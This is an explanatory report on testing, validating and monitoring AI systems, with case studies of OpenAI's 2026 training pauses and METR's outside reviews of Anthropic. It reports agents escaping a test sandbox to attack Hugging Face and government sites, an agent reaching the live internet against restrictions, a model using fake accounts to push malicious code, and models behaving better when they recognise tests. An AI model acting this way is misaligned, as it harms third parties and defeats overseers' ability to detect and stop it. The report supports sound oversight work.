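# Testing, validating and monitoring AI systems: who oversees what, from development to maintenance

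## Phases, activities and levels of AI oversight

AI oversight is the work of finding out what an AI system does, judging whether that is acceptable, and stepping in when it is not. People do this work in the companies that build AI systems, in the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use them, in regulatory agencies and in governments. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of watching a system and intervening when it goes wrong. They warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

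AI systems are harder to oversee than most products because they seldom stay the same after inspection. Developers update them, users find new uses for them, and the conditions around them change. A system also includes more than its model, which is the trained program that turns an input into an output. It has instructions, data sources, software tools, permissions and safeguards, and a change to any of these can change the system's output. Oversight therefore has to cover the whole lifecycle, from development through deployment and maintenance to retirement.

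### One tool through three phases

In an invented example, a software company makes a triage tool for hospital emergency departments, using a language model rented from a larger AI company. The tool reads the nurse's notes and the patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and proposes an urgency level from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). The nurse makes the final decision. The worst error is a level of 4 or 5 for a patient whose life is in danger.

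Development covers everything up to release. During deployment, a hospital installs the tool, checks it on site and starts to rely on it. Maintenance is the long period from then until the tool is permanently switched off. In practice the phases overlap. One hospital may be in its third year with the tool while another is installing it and the company is working on the next version.

Testing means running the system on chosen tasks or attacks to measure what it does. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a test as a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Validation checks that a system is fit for a stated use in the setting where people will use it, so it also requires knowledge of the user, the place and the purpose. For example, a test might show that the triage tool agrees with senior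 doctors on 95% of past records from two city hospitals. Validation would still be needed to establish whether the tool suits a rural hospital where nurses write in shorthand and the nearest surgeon is an hour away. The definitions of both terms are still unsettled, and NIST asked for comments on them when it released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing assessments.

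Monitoring means collecting evidence about a system in use and acting on that evidence. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on 87 papers and three workshops, divides monitoring into six kinds. At the hospital, staff would check whether the tool still spots heart attacks (functionality), whether it stays online at night (operations), whether nurses still overrule it when they should (human factors), whether anyone can manipulate it (security), whether its use complies with the law (compliance), and how it affects patients' health at large (large-scale impacts).

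Each activity has some place in every phase:

| | Testing | Validation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The company runs the tool on past records and on deliberately misleading notes | Emergency doctors check that the urgency levels make sense for the intended patients | The company records baseline results and chooses what the live tool will log |
| Deployment | The hospital runs a fixed set of cases through the installed version | The tool runs silently for a month beside the nurses, and the hospital compares its ratings with what happened to the patients | Staff track overrides, missed emergencies and outages from the first live day |
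| Maintenance | The company repeats its tests after each update and adds cases from past failures | The hospital repeats the silent month before it uses the tool on children | Hospital and company watch for changes in patients, notes and errors, and a named person can switch the tool off |

### Why one test before release is not enough

If the company tests its tool thoroughly but stops once it passes, the first problem may be drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or surroundings that alters its performance. Drift can make the tool worse even though nobody has changed it. For example, a new virus might bring in patients with unfamiliar symptoms, or the hospital might give its nurses dictation software that makes their notes longer and less structured.

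Drift is easy to miss. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) covers filters that screen what passes between a language model and its users. These filters are built on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the calibration data. The paper cites recent work in which a small drift ruined a filter's accuracy while its confidence stayed high. A hospital that relied on the tool's own confidence score to detect drift could therefore get no warning. Comparing the tool's ratings with patient outcomes is safer but slow, because the correct answers needed for checking are often late, costly or missing, as Rao and colleagues found. For example, a patient whom the tool sent home may go to a different hospital three days later.

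Updates raise another difficulty, because test results describe the version that the company tested. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes recording the exact configuration behind each piece of evidence and a date for reviewing it. The larger the change to the system, the more it would weaken the evidence. If a result depends critically on the language model, a small patch to that model triggers a review, a minor new version triggers a retest, and a major one voids the result. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme improves decisions, and it has no rule for small patches that accumulate, but it gives the company a better option than repeating every test or none.

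The hospital may also start using the tool in new ways, such as on children or on its telephone line, where there is no pulse reading. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) shows how much the conditions of use matter by comparing 34 models on the same medical questions. The average rate of high-risk errors was 12.0% when the models answered from memory and 2.6% when they received clean evidence with the question. Neither figure holds for all conditions, so a buyer who reads the lower one in a brochure learns little about how the tool will perform when connected to a messy records system.

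Users and attackers may also get more out of a model than its testers did. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a computer security benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. Other researchers then wrote better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when given several. Testing can prove that a system has an ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester did not try the right approach. Rao and colleagues note that some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

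### Rare failures and the rule of three

Even if nothing changed after release, a test of ordinary size could not rule out rare failures. Suppose the tool misses a fraction *p* of critically ill patients and each case is independent. The chance that it gets *n* such patients right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it misses none of the *n* patients in a test, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that result would have had only a 5% chance, given by (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, this bound is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small.

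This is the "rule of three", which drug-safety staff use when a trial finds no case of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Three hundred trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Srivastava gives the exact counts, which grow about tenfold each time the bound falls tenfold: 29 trials without a failure for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

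A test with no misses on 300 records is compatible with a miss rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, there would be about 36 misses a year at a hospital that sees ten critically ill patients a day (3,650 a year), and about 3,650 across a hundred such hospitals. The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) explains that the expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of queries, and that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in that number.

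The rule holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use. AI tests often break both conditions. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested each prompt three times on each model. It found no failures in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, while a small group of prompts produced most of the failures, some of them on every attempt. Three clean answers to one prompt are weak evidence, since the exact formula rules out only failure rates above 63% for that prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewriting a query without changing its meaning can shift the probability of a harmful answer. A tester who tries one wording per case therefore learns little about other wordings. Rewriting thirty patient records ten times each also gives fewer than 300 independent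 trials.

A second model also does not reliably catch what the first one misses. On the worst question in the comparison of clinical models, all 34 gave a wrong answer and 33 made a high-risk error, so a hospital that consulted several of them would have received only wrong answers.

A mismatch between the test and real use does even more damage. Suppose the triage tool misses one in five critically ill patients who speak through an interpreter, and nobody else. If such patients make up 1% of the test records, the overall failure rate is 0.2%, and a test on 300 records will find no misses more often than not. The company reports an upper bound of 1%, which is valid only for the population it tested. If a hospital then installs the tool in a district where one patient in five needs an interpreter, it will miss 4% of the critically ill, four times the reported bound.

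Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest probability of a bad response to any query in a set grows predictably as the set gets larger. They used this trend to forecast failures across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. Such a forecast still depends on test queries that resemble real ones. The hospital in the example would learn about its interpreter problem only from a local validation that included the affected patients, or from monitoring results that somebody reads.

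### Four levels

Organisations at four levels share this work, and each has something the others lack.

The corporate level includes the developer and the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use. Developers have the model itself, so they can retrain it, examine it before anyone outside knows it exists, and stop its release. The largest developers also write safety frameworks that set out which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. A deployer such as a hospital has the patients and the staff. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further, using brain scans as an example. A radiologist corrects a single faulty report, a system designer watches for drift across many scans, and a compliance officer can demand retraining. Information passes poorly between developers and deployers. NIST notes in its outline that a model's developer is unlikely to know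 how resellers and end users will employ it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight.

Sector regulators, such as a medical-device agency or a transport authority, know what counts as a failure in their field and how serious the consequences are. They can also compare incidents across sites. A hospital may see one missed heart attack as bad luck, but forty at hospitals running the same version of a system suggest a defect. Pooling data also helps with rare failures, since a single hospital with ten critically ill patients a day needs 300 days to collect 3,000 cases, while a hundred such hospitals need three days.

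National governments have the legal power to demand documents from a company, fine it, or take a product off the market. Sector regulators also get their powers from national law. Governments can make rules for general-purpose models, which belong to no single sector. They also hold classified information that matters for some tests. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a private evaluator has trouble judging whether a model would help hostile states, because information on what those states can do is classified.

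International oversight can cover AI systems that span several countries. The triage tool may run on a model from one country, come from a company in a second and serve a hospital in a third, and no single government has authority over all of them. International bodies can agree on common methods and pass warnings across borders, but most cannot compel anyone to act. The European Union is an exception, since its AI Act binds companies in every member state. Standards are less binding. NIST plans to submit its draft on testing to a US committee, which may propose it to a joint subcommittee of two international standards organisations, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). From then on, NIST expects to have no more influence over the text than any other contributor.

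Two voluntary standards guide AI oversight at the corporate level. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) groups the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the context and its risks), measure (test and track them) and manage (act on the results). The accompanying Playbook suggests that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems and decide for themselves how much drift to accept. NIST is now revising the framework, in part because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The second standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Organisations can seek certification against it, but a certified company could still sell a poor triage tool. Srivastava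 notes that both standards describe what an organisation should achieve and govern, but leave open how a test result should lead to a decision to use a system.

Neither standard settles who does what when several organisations are involved. Participants at NIST's 2025 workshops, which drew over 250 people, asked who should monitor the systems, who should repair the damage after an incident, and who could act on a finding. Rao and colleagues list all three questions as open. Nine real cases, the first inside a single company, provide evidence on what oversight requires in each phase, who should carry it out, and how the four levels connect.

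## Oversight during development: OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, twice paused training of its most advanced models in 2026, after models still in development reached the internet without permission. It made both decisions itself, and it also wrote the safety framework, the policy that guides such decisions.

### From a test result to a decision

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the frameworks use if-then rules. The company names a danger, such as help with cyberattacks, describes the level of ability at which a model would make that danger serious, and tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches that level, the company must strengthen its safeguards,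 and if it cannot, it should stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model is Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

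OpenAI followed this procedure in August 2026 while evaluating an unreleased model called Astra. A model can count as Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra could do this. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began to monitor every task in which the model acted as an agent, taking actions by itself. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

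OpenAI imposed controls more than three weeks before it had a firm answer. Because a failed test proves little, a company that waits for certainty will usually act late.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Few frameworks bind a company this firmly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

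| Area | What the framework should contain | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | Ways of finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

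Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. For loss of control over a model, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Commitments to pause were also weakly worded. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like halting development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. A company could consider a pause, continue development and still have kept such a promise, so an outsider could hardly show that it had been broken.

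The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. They also involve judgement and are based on the standards of much older industries. A low score means that nobody outside the company could rely on it to stop in an emergency, though it might still do so.

### The first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards lowered so that the tests would show their full ability. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

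According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an internal service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the crash as a security incident the next day. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the discovery of the attack on Hugging Face to 20 July. If both dates are right, OpenAI took about two weeks after the first sign of trouble to discover that its agents were attacking another company.

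OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In late July, according to Kahn, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

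OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made most of this public on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended. The statement gave the Hugging Face incident and the Astra result as the reasons for the pause, but did not name who ordered it. The 7 August announcement had mentioned only a pause in some work with Astra.

OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, and introduced a stricter system. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated checks. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that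 the alarm is false.

The new default favours stopping, so false alarms are expensive. Monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this text does not always reflect a model's real goals.

### The second pause

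The new system faced a real incident within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run sent questions to a public chatbot, although it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started to examine it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown had failed. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

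OpenAI then extended the stop to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, though accounts differ on when. 日本時事新聞 dates the wider pause from 20 September to 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision on Friday 25 September or shortly after. In its own report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI says only that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. If Condon is right, other runs may have continued for five days behind the same faulty barrier.

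The public learned of the incident on 25 September, when OpenAI published that report. Around the same time, the company warned several US federal agencies that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on their websites, but those warnings concerned events from the summer. It is unclear whether any authority heard about the September incident before the public did. The report attributes the decision to pause to "we", so it is again unknown who made it. Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack the system again in tests. It also judged for itself when it had met these conditions.

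### Safety cases, review gates and a way to halt jobs

On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, to training. Stelling and colleagues explain that for frontier AI, the argument usually takes one of three forms: the model is unable to do serious harm, outside controls would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it.

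The training run of 20 September already had a safety case, which relied on outside controls. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model could in fact reach the internet. Monitoring caught it, but this did little good for two and a half hours, because neither assumption covered how quickly anyone could stop the run. The written safety case did not prevent the failure, though it made it easier to see which part had failed. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

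On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. To move from one stage to the next, a model must pass a review of both its own behaviour and the safeguards around it. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it, cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
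| Staff use | Employees use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own training to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and the public use it | The same training and filters, plus investigations after the event |

The review before staff use matters because staff use gives the model access to the company's own systems. OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves. Before a release, the company runs more tests and publishes the results. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

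*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how employees' use of a model built to work alone for long periods exposed bad behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused employees' access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be minor. It then restored limited access. The episode supports introducing such models gradually, but doing so puts the company's own staff and systems at risk from any faults the first tests miss.

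The Safety Advisory Group can examine decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Any employee can propose that OpenAI make an incident public. If colleagues disagree, the advisory group decides, so the final decision on disclosure is also made inside the company.

OpenAI built a central system to track research jobs across its computers and stop them faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system breaks down. It works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program.

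The 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided to stop the job. On 20 September the monitor and the first human check took up to 18 minutes, which a faster switch would not have shortened. The new system could have saved most of the following two and a half hours if the delay came from a broken shutdown mechanism, but not if staff could not agree on what to do. OpenAI has removed the need for a human decision for one kind of event. If the monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet, the job should stop automatically.

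### Harm before release and the limits of outside power

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the July break-in. The model damaged another company's security, but a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of further incidents during testing. Kahn reports that some of these incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

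The thresholds in OpenAI's framework may also have been a poor guide to this danger. The July model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, not Critical. If the research model deserved the same rating, the framework's strictest development rules did not apply to it. The model's ability was only part of the problem, since thousands of agents were running with lowered safeguards and hundreds joined the attack. In November OpenAI gave similar reasons for tighter control of research: the models have not finished their safety training, they may work in larger groups than customers can use, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents working on a single mathematical problem.

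Only OpenAI could have responded within minutes on 20 September, because no one else had the live records and the means to stop the run. It also accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research after the July incident. An outside authority could still have checked beforehand that the shutdown worked.

Outsiders could see only what OpenAI published or the traces its agents left on other people's systems. The research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and Kahn reports that the company had not replied to questions about it. Investigation from outside cannot reveal a failure that stays within the developer's computers. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published reports on the July incident, but only after the damage had occurred.

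Outsiders had even less power to force a pause. The framework is OpenAI's own policy, and *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting it in August. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that its rival Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Each company decided for itself whether it had reason to stop. In September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

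OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate policy for the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers released models, but it covers internal models only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI has asked governments to require developers to secure their systems. It also wants public institutions to test models before deployment, but such tests would have missed the July model unless they also covered models that a company never intends to deploy.

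## Review by an outside evaluator: METR's assessments of Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has let an outside organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), check some of its judgements about risk. At OpenAI, by contrast, the people who judged when training could safely resume worked for the company. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews what developers write about them. In autumn 2026 it examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, was low. It also examined Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research.

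*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in choosing who reviews an AI system. A company's own reviewers may have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may lack critical data. The value of an outside review therefore depends largely on the terms the company and the reviewer agree on.

### How a review works

Anthropic first writes a risk report, a long document on how much danger its models pose and why, and gives METR a fuller version than the public will see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR knew what other readers would miss. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it received five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, along with other unpublished evidence. METR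 writes its review, Anthropic checks the text for confidential information, and METR publishes it.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The argument rested partly on an internal survey about how people used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation supported it, but it would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

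On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators could study the material and publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, and the company cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still make them redact some sensitive findings.

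### Levels of access and their cost in security

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide outside evaluators' access into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They combine the first two into three levels, partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

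| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

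Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. For example, if they can query a version of the model that does not refuse requests, they can tell whether the ordinary version is unable to do a task or only refuses to do it. Evaluators also need time to fix faulty tests and repeat them. Charnock and colleagues note that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

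Each level also exposes more of the developer's secrets. An outsider can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design. Someone who can retrain the model and inspect its safety filters learns how to defeat them. Evaluators who work with several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another. METR, for example, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners.

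Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms. A developer can also let evaluators examine a model's internals through a controlled interface without handing over the model. These arrangements take staff time, and some of the technical tools are still too slow or awkward for routine large-scale use.

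Even with deeper access, an evaluator may not be able to measure the limits of a model's ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and it did so well that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its ability. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

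### The October review of misalignment risk

Anthropic published its next risk report, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. It covered the models the company had on 15 July, including one it had not released. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

The company supported the rating with eight claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others were that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm if a model did misbehave. Together, the claims cover the three usual arguments in an AI safety case.

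Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the work before the new arrangement began, and they read only the internal version of the report. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the text, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

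METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It placed much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. They were also not confident that their methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

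Anthropic and METR therefore reached the same rating for different reasons. An argument based on good safeguards could still hold for a more capable model if the safeguards kept up. METR's argument relied on the models' limited ability and stops holding as ability grows, so its agreement about the July models offers little reassurance about their successors.

A reviewer who reads only a company's own report also cannot find what the company has overlooked. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. METR could not have found that gap by checking the logic of a report whose writers were unaware of it. Finding it would have required tests of the live system or access to its records.

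### The November assessment of research speed

METR had much better access for its second project. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

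The team wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. It relied mainly on Anthropic's adaptation of an index by the research group Epoch AI. The adapted index combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
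| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The lower figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its progress look smaller by comparison.

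METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and stressed how uncertain this was. If the pace has doubled and the guess is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers at the company told METR they saw "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

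AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check the answer. METR does not know how closely progress on these tasks tracks progress on messier work. Models also already score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

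Readers cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could not discuss, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

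METR's assessments do not always require this much redaction. Earlier in the year, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot. It stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The November project dealt with research methods and the pace of progress, which are probably more valuable to competitors.

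While the project was under way, Anthropic also dropped a check METR had planned of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so outsiders still have to take the company's word for how much computing power it uses for safety.

### The August report and Anthropic's threshold

On the same day, METR reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August about research speed. Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. It also concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

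Part of the dispute was about wording. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic had been, which only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out.

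Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, which covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. Anthropic said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models, so it did not concede that the July models had met the threshold. The timing does not show whether METR's review influenced the decision.

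### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, and even unlimited access would not solve this problem for evaluators. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report and accepts that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In a test by the UK's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training had improved the models or they had realised they were being tested. The results would look equally good in either case, so repeating the test would not settle the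 matter.

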